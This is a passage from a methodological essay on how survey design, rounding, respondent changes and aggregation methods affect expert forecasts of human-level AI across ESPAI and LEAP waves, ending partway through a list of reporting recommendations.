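The median answer implies a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years with fixed probabilities, but only 30% with fixed years. When Grace and colleagues combined everyone's answers within each format, the forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years with fixed probabilities and within 34 years with fixed years. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the two groups should have had the same beliefs on average. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar effect in 2019, when timelines were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities.

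Nobody knows which format comes closer to what researchers believe. This matters less for comparing waves, because each format goes to about half of the respondents every time, so the effect of format cancels out if it stays the same size. Dropping the fixed-years format in 2023 would by itself have moved the combined forecast for HLMI from 24 years away to 17.

The fixed-years question about HLMI uses 10, 20 and 40 years, although all the others use 10, 20 and 50. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the organisers kept it so that later answers would be comparable. They were right to do so, because respondents may take the list of years as a hint about where the answer lies.

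The fixed-years questions refer to a different calendar year in every wave. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first ESPAI and by 2043 in the 2023 one. As Adamczewski points out, an analyst who wants to compare the same calendar year must first draw a complete curve through each respondent's three points to estimate their answers for years the survey didn't ask about.

### What numbers leave in place

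People round their answers, which creates additional thresholds. An expert who answers in multiples of ten writes 40% until her belief passes 45%, then 50%. If she switches to multiples of five, she reports a belief of 43% as 45% instead of 40%.

Rounding can strongly affect a survey's median. In the 2023 ESPAI, some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, and 47% of them gave 10% or more. Others estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI systems would have the same result. Their median was 10%, and 51% gave 10% or more. A difference of four percentage points doubled the median because very few people choose a number between 5 and 10. Wording also matters even when answers are numerical, since the second question received higher estimates although losing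 control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

Rounding can make a forecast date later even when the respondent's expectation has not changed. Someone who expects HLMI in 2043 would write "20 years" in 2023. Two years later the exact answer would be 18, but she might round it to 20 again, and the organisers would record 2045. Similar rounding may explain why the number of years forecast changed little between the early surveys. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of HLMI within 42 years, and researchers surveyed in 2019 gave even odds within 41 years, as would be expected if many people thought of it as about 40 years away.

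Some respondents also write 50% to mean they have no idea. If a fifth of respondents do this and the rest average 30%, the overall average is 34%. If only a tenth do it in the next wave, because the subject has become more familiar, the average falls to 32% and researchers seem to have become more doubtful. A respondent who gives 50% for all three periods is probably doing this, but the organisers' main check for logical errors would not exclude her answers, because it removes only probabilities that fall as time passes. The fixed-probabilities format avoids the problem by supplying the percentages, although a respondent with no idea must still invent a number of years.

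ESPAI respondents seem to use some numbers in unintended ways. When the organisers asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, half the researcher effort and so on, far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

Asking for numerical probabilities does not settle what counts as reaching a milestone. The best evidence that this criterion matters is the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. In 2023, different random groups answered the two questions, and their forecasts for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. Both groups gave numbers and answered in the same few weeks, so neither a different use of "likely" nor a change of opinion can explain the gap.

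Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they describe two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have just been thinking about an especially difficult job. In 2023, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers). If better coding tools lead later respondents to name other jobs, the event they picture when they answer the FAOL question may change too.

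A changed definition can hide a change in belief as well as create the appearance of one. The new respondents in 2019 forecast when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier than the original milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply, so if beliefs had not changed, the forecast date should have been earlier. It hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. Researchers may have become more sceptical about the original milestone, or they may have paid little attention to the exact definition.

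Survey waves can remain comparable after a wording change if organisers test its effect. For the 2023 wave, ESPAI's organisers wanted to add research on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research. They showed half the respondents the old list and half the new one, then compared how much priority the two groups would give the field. With 1,329 answers, they found no significant difference (p = 0.56) and combined the groups. They did not test every change this way. AI Impacts also mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and range-frequency theory gives some reason to think that order could affect answers.

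### Percentages and odds

The answer format can greatly change a numerical estimate. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, while people who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million. These medians come from *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first is 750,000 times the second, which fits Grace and colleagues' description of answers "nearly six orders of magnitude apart". Grace and colleagues describe the question as being about existential risk from AI, whereas the post describes it as being about human extinction in general.

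The gap is 13.6 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.4 for a rise in belief from 50% to 60%, like the one in the first example of threshold drift. If an organiser switched formats between waves, the effect on forecasts of rare events could be larger than all other differences between the waves.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the information people saw before answering. According to AI Impacts, those who answered in odds had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The examples may have made them think that extinction was much less probable, or the "1 in X" format may have made very small numbers easier to express. Giving the examples to half of the people in each format would have separated the two effects.

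The respondents were also college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, doubts that the result undermines her survey. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and have probably seen comparisons with other rare events, also give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is a good reply to the idea that 5% is only a rounding error, but a weaker one to the possibility that many respondents have no settled belief and base their answers on the question's format.

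The problem is probably much smaller for timelines, because most of the answers that matter lie between 10% and 90%, and it is easy to see that "1 in 2" and 50% are the same chance. But the experiment concerned a rare event, so it provides no direct evidence about this range.

### Forecasts that a panel will settle

LEAP can resolve some of its questions using a public benchmark. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. LEAP will resolve that question using a benchmark published by the research organisation METR. No such benchmark exists for questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), so LEAP has its own panelists resolve them later.

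The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen. The definition requires a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It uses human performance in 2025 as the baseline, which keeps the standard from rising as AI tools make workers more productive. However, a footnote in the announcement describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is stricter.

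A panelist who answers this question has to forecast both the technology and the panel:

forecast = P(criteria met) × P(panel agrees if met) + P(criteria not met) × P(panel agrees if not met)

An expert might give AI a 60% chance of meeting the criteria by some date. She thinks there is an 80% chance the panel would agree that AI had met them if it had, and a 15% chance if it had not, so her forecast that the panel will agree is 54%. In a later wave she still believes 60%, but she has noticed that her colleagues are becoming easier to impress, so she raises the 80% to 95% and the 15% to 25%. Her forecast rises to 67%. She has answered the question correctly and her own standards have not changed. The 13-point increase looks like optimism about AI, but it comes from her guess about other people's standards.

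Asking what others will say has this drawback, but it makes the question possible to settle. A LEAP report author defended such questions in a reply to the critical post because they let the organisers reward accuracy. A commenter on a later post added that they can make people more honest about views they would hesitate to express as their own. But a series of these forecasts can't serve as a check on drift, because the forecasts include any drift that forecasters expect.

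The critical post was mainly about another LEAP question, which described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for actual progress. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

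A predicted share of votes isn't generally a probability. An expert might think there is a 90% chance that a quarter of panelists will choose "rapid" and a 10% chance that 70% will. The average share is 29.5%, so she would write about 30%, although she thinks there is only a 10% chance that most panelists will choose it. The two numbers agree only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous, whichever answer it chooses, and reports her average expectation.

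The post's author raised this objection on 20 November 2025. By 2 December the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The author gives much of the credit to the blogger titotal, who explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute changed only its description of the results, and the question and answers stayed the same. Anyone who compares these forecasts with later ones should use the corrected description, to avoid mistaking the new wording for a change in what experts believe.

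The critic also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. With no option for less progress, the scenarios could pull respondents' expectations upwards. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower. Even a detailed description does little to make readers apply the same criterion for a milestone. The author noted that some people in 2025 thought the slow scenario had already arrived, while the critic thought it described something close to AGI.

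### Who answers

ESPAI's organisers changed much more about their respondents than about their questions between 2022 and 2023:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers invited | A random half of the authors | All authors with an address the organisers could find |
| Time of year | June to August | October |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
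| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| Timing answers excluded | About 4% | About 8% |
| Value used for "never" | The longest time that anyone else gave | 100 million years |

The new venues probably had little effect on the timelines. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of the 2023 participants who had published at the original two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, with the others. The dates by which the two groups gave a 50% chance differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by less than six months for most narrower milestones. The largest difference was 6.3 years, for FAOL. Since the newcomers made up 42% of the sample, including them could have moved the overall FAOL date by about 2.6 years, which is small compared with the 48-year drop between the two waves.

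That comparison can't show whether the conferences had changed. Researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2022 might differ from those who published there a year earlier, for example because more newcomers had entered the field. Of the characteristics the organisers recorded, where respondents studied matters most. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up almost 40% of those who gave a region in 2023. A rise of ten percentage points in their share since the previous wave would have moved the overall date about one year closer. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would not explain the full 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast.

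Payment affects who takes part. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers then offered everyone the money. A reward should attract people who don't care much about the subject, which makes the sample more representative but can also make it differ from earlier samples.

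To see who was missing from the 2023 survey, the organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. This need not distort a trend, because the bias is roughly constant if industry researchers are equally reluctant in every wave. It would distort the trend if, for example, companies started to discourage employees from taking part and industry researchers had different timelines from academics.

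The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, which matters most for questions near the end. If the 2022 respondents who stopped early were less interested in AI's future than those who finished, the later answers came from a more enthusiastic group. Dropout could have caused very little bias of this kind in 2023, because only 5% stopped early.

Past waves can also influence new ones. The invitations link to previous surveys, so respondents can read their colleagues' earlier predictions before making their own. If many did this, their answers would stay closer to the old results than their beliefs did. Some respondents also remember taking an earlier survey. AI Impacts notes that expanding to six venues reduced the proportion who might have seen the survey before.

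For the 2024 wave, the organisers wrote to tens of thousands of researchers and added a link where those who declined could give their reasons. Only 12 people used the link. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to present-day harms. Twelve volunteers can't show how common this motive is. But such refusals are related to people's views about AI, so they could bias a trend if they became more common as the survey grew better known.

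Waves also differ in what happens while they are open. LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May METR added a new model to its benchmark, which raised the length of the longest tasks that an AI completed 80% of the time from about an hour and a half to just over three hours. Only panelists who answered in the last few days could have known about this result. In the 2019 survey, a technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, and the organisers sent a corrected version in March 2020, about five months after the main survey had closed.

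### Asking the same people again

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had responded to the first ESPAI in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to a usable earlier answer. These people got the original definition of HLMI and format, so neither a new sample nor a new question can explain a change in their forecasts.

Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The surveys were three years apart, so HLMI went from 46 to 57 years away. The change was not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to rule out either a substantial delay or no change. Still, the larger samples of different people moved by only two years over the same period, with an easier definition in the second survey. Someone who saw only those samples would have concluded that opinion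 was stable, even though the people who answered twice may have become more sceptical.

The panel underrepresented researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner. They made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not. This imbalance alone can't explain the move from 2062 to 2076, because both dates come from the same 49 people. But if researchers from Asia changed their minds differently, the panel results would mostly not show it. When Zhang and colleagues considered all the recorded characteristics together, none significantly predicted who replied.

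LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) answered in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later matched 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves. In both waves, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

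Dropout could not have caused that increase, because the institute compared the same people across waves. If it had compared everyone in each wave, and a fifth of the panel had left between them, those who left would have had to rate AI almost a whole level lower than those who stayed to produce a rise of 0.20. The fixed examples also help keep the scale constant, since electricity was as important in the eighth wave as in the first. But a panelist who has come to see electricity as less important will rate AI higher by comparison.

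The effects of practice are harder to remove than those of dropout. LEAP sends out surveys every month, so a panelist in the eighth wave has much more recent practice at forecasting AI than she had in the first. She may know the definitions better, have learned to avoid extreme probabilities, or have grown tired and started to round more. As with the Bright Line Watch surveys, these effects are hard to distinguish from the departure of poorer forecasters. LEAP could measure the effect of practice by recruiting new experts each year and giving them the same questions as the experienced ones. If both groups gave the same answers, practice would probably not be an important cause of the trend.

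### From many answers to one date

ESPAI's organisers fit a gamma distribution, a flexible type of curve, to each respondent's three points. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year to produce the published curve, which respondents never see. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found some large errors, such as a fitted curve that put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 99.98% when the respondent had said 90%. When he replaced the gamma with curves that match all three points exactly, the combined result hardly changed, so errors in individual fits seem to matter little once hundreds of fits are combined.

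The choice between a mean and a median matters more. If five experts put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 20%, 90% and 95%, the mean is 42% and the median is 20%. If the middle expert moves to 60%, the mean rises by 8 points and the median by 40. If the most sceptical expert instead moves from 2% to 15%, the median doesn't change. A survey can therefore show a large change or none, depending on whether it reports the mean or the median and on which experts changed their minds.

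Adamczewski found that FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. With so few people in between, a small shift in the balance between the clusters can make the median jump. He uses the median for his own summary but has very little confidence that it is better than the mean.

Averaging the years directly would be useless because some respondents answer "never". In the 2023 data, the mean time until a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. Four answers coded as 100 million years, among about 875 respondents, would be enough to produce that mean. ESPAI's organisers avoid the problem by averaging probabilities, and they report that the exact value they use for "never" does not affect their results.

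Adamczewski also combined HLMI and FAOL, on the grounds that they are nearly the same event. His reanalysis of the 2023 data gives these dates:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The "expert forecast" from a single wave is 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on the row. Most readers will see only the earliest of these. Adamczewski found that, of seven articles citing HLMI or FAOL results from the 2023 survey, six reported only HLMI and none reported only FAOL.

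The median curve also makes experts look more certain of the date. His combined forecast takes 55 years to rise from a 20% to an 80% chance, compared with 79 years for HLMI under the older method. An average of probabilities becomes wide both because individual experts are uncertain and because they disagree. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, uncertainty and disagreement each account for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts.

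Using one method for every wave prevents most false trends of this kind, and Grace and colleagues do so when they compare 2016, 2022 and 2023. False trends can still appear when a reader compares dates from different papers. The published forecast from the 2016 survey was 2061, but Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of each gamma curve's two parameters. Their forecast from the 2019 survey was 2060. Compared with the published 2061, that puts HLMI one year earlier, but using their method for both surveys puts it two years later.

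## What drift could explain in the fall of AI timelines

ESPAI's headline dates have moved much closer to the present since 2016. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves. The fourth wave took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published its results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that wave are as reported by Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet.

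| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts originally gave 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, and Portfolio still uses it. Whether we use that date or the revised one, almost all of the fall came after 2022. Between the first two waves, the HLMI date hardly changed and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

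Portfolio describes the horizon as shrinking from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier.

Chance is a poor explanation for the drop between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found a significant difference between the two surveys for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). The format of the question doesn't explain the drop either. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years gave later dates, but they still put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

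A habit of placing human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the question is asked, also fails to explain the fall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this pattern a "moving horizon". The evidence for it comes from a small dataset that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2015. Respondents with this habit would keep the forecast distance constant, but in ESPAI it has more than halved. The forecasts in the last two waves do fall within the 15-to-25-year range, so the habit could still slow or hide later changes.

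### The one repeated question about "likely"

No published study appears to have tested an AI expert survey for threshold drift. ESPAI does have one question on which an outsider can try, because it offered the same five worded answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asks how likely respondents find the argument for an intelligence explosion to be broadly correct. AI Impacts published these shares:

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
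|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The ordered probit turns the shares into boundaries, measured in standard deviations from the average belief in the same wave. In 2023, for example, 91% of respondents chose something below "quite likely", so that boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(0.91), or 1.34. The full set is:

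| Boundary | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" to "quite likely" | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| "About even" to "likely" | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| "Unlikely" to "about even" | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| "Quite unlikely" to "unlikely" | −0.67 | −0.84 | −0.74 |

If the thresholds stayed fixed while the average belief and its spread changed, the boundaries of any two waves must lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

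boundary in one wave = α + β × boundary in the other

α reflects the shift in average belief, and β reflects the change in spread. Each wave after the first adds four boundaries but only two quantities to estimate, so three waves provide four checks on the model.

A model with one set of thresholds for all three waves fits fairly well. Its best-fitting version reproduces every share to within four percentage points. The fit is worst for "likely", where the model gives 23% for 2022 and about 20% for 2016, compared with 26% and 17% in the surveys. The estimated average beliefs in the three waves differ by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

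Whether errors of this size could be due to chance depends on how many people answered. AI Impacts counted 299 answers in 2023, when each participant who received this part of the survey got one of three related questions. It reports no count for the earlier waves. If a third of all respondents answered in those waves, there were about 117 answers in 2016 and 246 in 2022, and the misfit is well within sampling error (χ² = 4.5 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.34). If every respondent had answered, p would be about 0.02, but that is an extreme assumption because respondents in all the waves received random subsets of the questions.

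With the smaller numbers, the test does not reject the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.45). There is therefore little evidence of a change on this question for either belief or drift to explain.

A good fit is weak evidence that thresholds stayed fixed, because thresholds and average belief could have risen together. The samples are also small. If respondents' beliefs had the spread that the printed ranges imply, the boundary for "quite likely" could have moved from 80% to about 73% or 86% between 2022 and 2023 without a statistically significant difference. A shift of all the thresholds together, or of average belief, could likewise go undetected if it was less than about six percentage points in either direction.

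If the fit had been bad, the cause could have been that thresholds moved by different amounts or that beliefs stopped following a normal curve. The second could happen if a field split between people who found the argument obvious and people who found it absurd. The slight bulge at "likely" in 2022 could come from either cause or from chance variation in the sample.

Hidden drift is also less plausible here because the answers have percentages beside them, which should keep the thresholds stable. If the people who answered "about even chance" were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the median respondent was at about 41% in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 43% in 2023. ESPAI also asks closely related questions that call for numerical probabilities, so thresholds for words don't affect the answers. The median chance that HLMI would greatly speed up technological improvement was 20% within two years and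 80% within thirty years in all three waves. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10% each time. Only the thirty-year figure for such machines moved, from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the two later waves. People favour round numbers, which makes medians slow to move, but there is no sign in these answers of a large rise in belief that stricter thresholds had concealed.

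Timelines are unlikely to have fallen because researchers became more willing in general to give answers that sound extravagant. That should also have made them more likely to endorse the intelligence explosion, but the share who put its chance above 60% fell from 33% to 29% between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers could still have become bolder about timelines without becoming bolder about an intelligence explosion.

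### Whether progress feels faster

In another ESPAI question, researchers say whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time working there. The answer options are worded, with no printed numbers to keep their meaning consistent. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023.

The Carlson-Parkin formula suits this question because "no difference" is a natural zero. If d is the smallest difference in speed that makes a researcher choose one half over the other, the average perceived acceleration is 2.0d in 2016, 1.4d in 2022 and 1.7d in 2023. If d stayed constant, researchers perceived less acceleration in 2023 than in 2016, even though their forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier.

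A moving threshold could explain this oddity if it widens with the pace of progress, as inflation experts' thresholds do with inflation. For perceived acceleration to have been the same in all three waves, d would need to have been 47% above its 2016 level in 2022 but only 19% above it in 2023. A threshold that rises with experience should not have fallen so soon. Changes in who answered are at least as good an explanation, since the respondents in each new sample look back on different years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a median career length of six years for the 2016 survey, so most respondents were comparing two quite short periods.

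### A looser idea of "every task"

A change in the criterion for reaching the milestone can move the forecast dates a long way. Drift in the meaning of "likely" can have little effect on them because the HLMI and FAOL questions ask for years or percentages.

Respondents have never applied the definition of HLMI strictly. Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in the first wave, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. But when asked when it would be feasible to automate the job of an AI researcher, the two groups gave dates 109 and 124 years away, respectively. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would also do AI research, so HLMI can't come first. Regional differences don't explain the inconsistency, because it appears within each region. Perhaps respondents pictured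 something less than "every task", or perhaps questions about occupations get later answers whichever occupation they name. In either case, the definition left a lot of room for interpretation, and the date would change if respondents in a later wave interpreted it differently.

How large a change would it take to produce the whole drop from 2060 to 2047? FAOL offers a rough measure, since respondents to that question seem to have a much stricter event in mind. Suppose that everyone who answered about HLMI in 2023 pictured the looser event, but that a share f of the 2022 respondents pictured the stricter one, and that beliefs about both events were the same in the two years. From the points that Adamczewski published on the 2023 curves, the chance by 2060 was somewhere between 56% and 61% for HLMI and about 25% for FAOL. The combined forecast for 2022 would then have reached 50% in 2060 if

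(1 − f) × 0.56 + f × 0.25 = 0.50

This gives an f of about a fifth, or nearly a third if we use 61% instead of 56%. So between a fifth and a third of respondents would have had to adopt a looser criterion in little more than a year.

ChatGPT appeared between the two waves, and a researcher who had just watched a single system write essays, programs and jokes could easily have come to read "every task" as every task done at a desk. But ChatGPT also gave researchers a good reason to change their expectations, and that change can explain the drop even if they read the question the same way in both waves.

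The FAOL results are also evidence against the explanation that respondents loosened their criterion for HLMI but not for FAOL. Counting from 2023, the previous wave's dates were 37 years away for HLMI and 141 for FAOL. The new dates were 24 and 93 years away, reductions of 35% and 34%. A year later, the remaining time shrank again, by 22% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. It fell by almost the same proportion for both milestones each time, as it would if researchers had come to expect faster progress towards both.

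Looser criteria could explain this only if the criteria for HLMI and FAOL had loosened to the same degree. That is less plausible for FAOL, because respondents to that question have just named an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. However, the near-perfect match is partly luck. Only 774 people answered the FAOL question in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI, and the FAOL curve is so flat around 50% that a small change in the average probability moves the 50% date by many years.

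Whether HLMI and FAOL moved closer together also depends on the scale. The gap between them narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, which could suggest that respondents had begun to see them as the same event. But FAOL was 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 4.1 times as far in 2024, so as a ratio the two moved slightly apart. The ratio rose more between 2016 and 2022, from 2.7 to 3.8. If the HLMI criterion alone loosened at any time, it probably did so in those six years, when the published HLMI date barely changed and the FAOL date moved later.

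Criteria can also become stricter. A researcher who uses AI every day learns how it fails, and may begin to require reliability that she would not have thought of in 2016. Her HLMI date would then be later than under her old criterion, and the published dates would understate how much expectations had changed. The ESPAI questions do not show which tendency was stronger.

### Concrete tasks

Respondents have less freedom to interpret a narrow task, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. In 2022 and 2023, ESPAI described 32 such tasks in identical words and defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The forecast date became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average it moved 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent, the average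 change is nearly three standard errors from zero.

Forecasts for HLMI, the vague milestone, moved 13 times as far in years as those for the concrete tasks, but proportions give a fairer comparison because most of the tasks were much closer to begin with. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If the typical task was seven years away, moving it one year closer is a 14% cut, compared with 35% for HLMI. A 14% cut would have brought HLMI forward by about five years. If the typical task was anywhere from five to ten years away, the same calculation gives between four and seven years.

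That leaves six to nine of the 13 years with no matching drop in the concrete forecasts. A looser criterion probably contributed at most about that much, and it could well have contributed much less, because several other things would produce the same gap.

The organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and a forecast of one or two years can't get much shorter. The fixed-years format asks about 10, 20 and 50 years, so it can record a change from four years to three only roughly. Researchers may also have learned something about generality from the new language models. If one system can acquire many skills at once, researchers may expect AI to master the whole list of human tasks sooner, even though their date for any single skill has barely changed. That would be a real change of belief about HLMI, with no drift in it.

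The vague milestones look much worse in the longer comparison, with 2016. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, the forecasts for 15 had moved later and those for three had moved earlier, while the forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Taken at face value, these changes mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI doing most of the individual tasks but more optimistic about it doing all of them.

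Some of this contradiction arises because in 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. When the expected date for a task approaches and AI still can't do it, the forecast has to move later. A milestone expected in 2061 is still too far away for this to have happened. The early forecasts were also imprecise, as some tasks had only 24 respondents each in 2016, compared with around 250 in 2023. Respondents may have judged the tasks themselves by stricter criteria, because "a good high school history essay" is also open to interpretation once a chatbot can write a passable one.

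The occupations fit the idea of a drift towards desk work better than the tasks do. In 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were later than in 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers was earlier. If respondents judge "every task" mainly by intellectual work, the HLMI forecast would move in the same direction as the one for AI researchers rather than the one for surgeons, and it did. But surgeons and truck drivers count towards FAOL as much as AI researchers do, and the FAOL forecast was also earlier in 2023 than in 2016. Four occupations is a small sample, and the organisers could test the idea more directly by asking respondents which tasks they had in mind when they gave their HLMI dates.

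On this evidence, changed expectations are the best explanation for most of the fall since 2022. Drift in the use of probability words explains almost none of the fall. A looser milestone criterion could explain up to about half of the 13-year drop in HLMI between 2022 and 2023, or somewhat more on the least favourable assumptions, but no one has shown that it explains any of it. There is no comparable estimate for the further five-year drop in 2024. That wave's response rate was 10%, down from 15%, which is another reason to be cautious about a change of that size.

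### When forecasters announce a new criterion

A changed criterion does little harm if the forecaster announces it. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, of the forecasting group AI Futures, gives an example from outside the surveys. They forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. The forecast relies partly on the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened the time horizon he requires for an automated coder. This change would have made his forecast date earlier even if he had expected the same progress as before.

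With a steady trend, a reader can work out how much of a revision comes from such a change:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(old requirement / new requirement)

Suppose AI time horizons double every four months, and a forecaster lowers the horizon she requires for a milestone from 2,000 hours to 500. That removes two doublings and brings her date eight months closer. If her forecast moved by a year in total, the other four months reflect a change in the progress she expects. She may have had an excellent reason to lower the requirement, such as finding that systems with modest horizons were more useful than she had thought. But the eight months still come from a new view of what the milestone takes, so a reader who wants to know whether progress has sped up should subtract them.

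Survey designers sometimes report changing a threshold, though respondents never do. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their definition of HLMI was a more demanding version of one from an earlier survey, which only required a machine to match a typical person in most professions. They noted that earlier surveys should therefore predict earlier dates, all else equal. Toby Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists almost the same HLMI question in 2017 and got similar results. Their median dates were 2061 and 2065, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI.

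The same rule determines which LEAP results from 2026 can be compared with older ones. LEAP's AGI question doesn't match HLMI because it uses a panel vote and focuses on non-physical work. If a LEAP date differed from ESPAI's 2042, that wouldn't show whether experts had changed their minds since December 2024, and averaging the two dates would only hide the difference. The matched panelists' ratings of AI's impact by 2040 can be compared over time, but their rise reflects a change in expected importance and can't be converted into years.

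### Reporting a comparison between waves

Most of the doubts above would be smaller if surveys and the articles about them followed a few habits.

- Print the question, the definition and the answer options from both waves, and mark every change. If an organiser has to change the wording, a random half of the new sample should get the old version.
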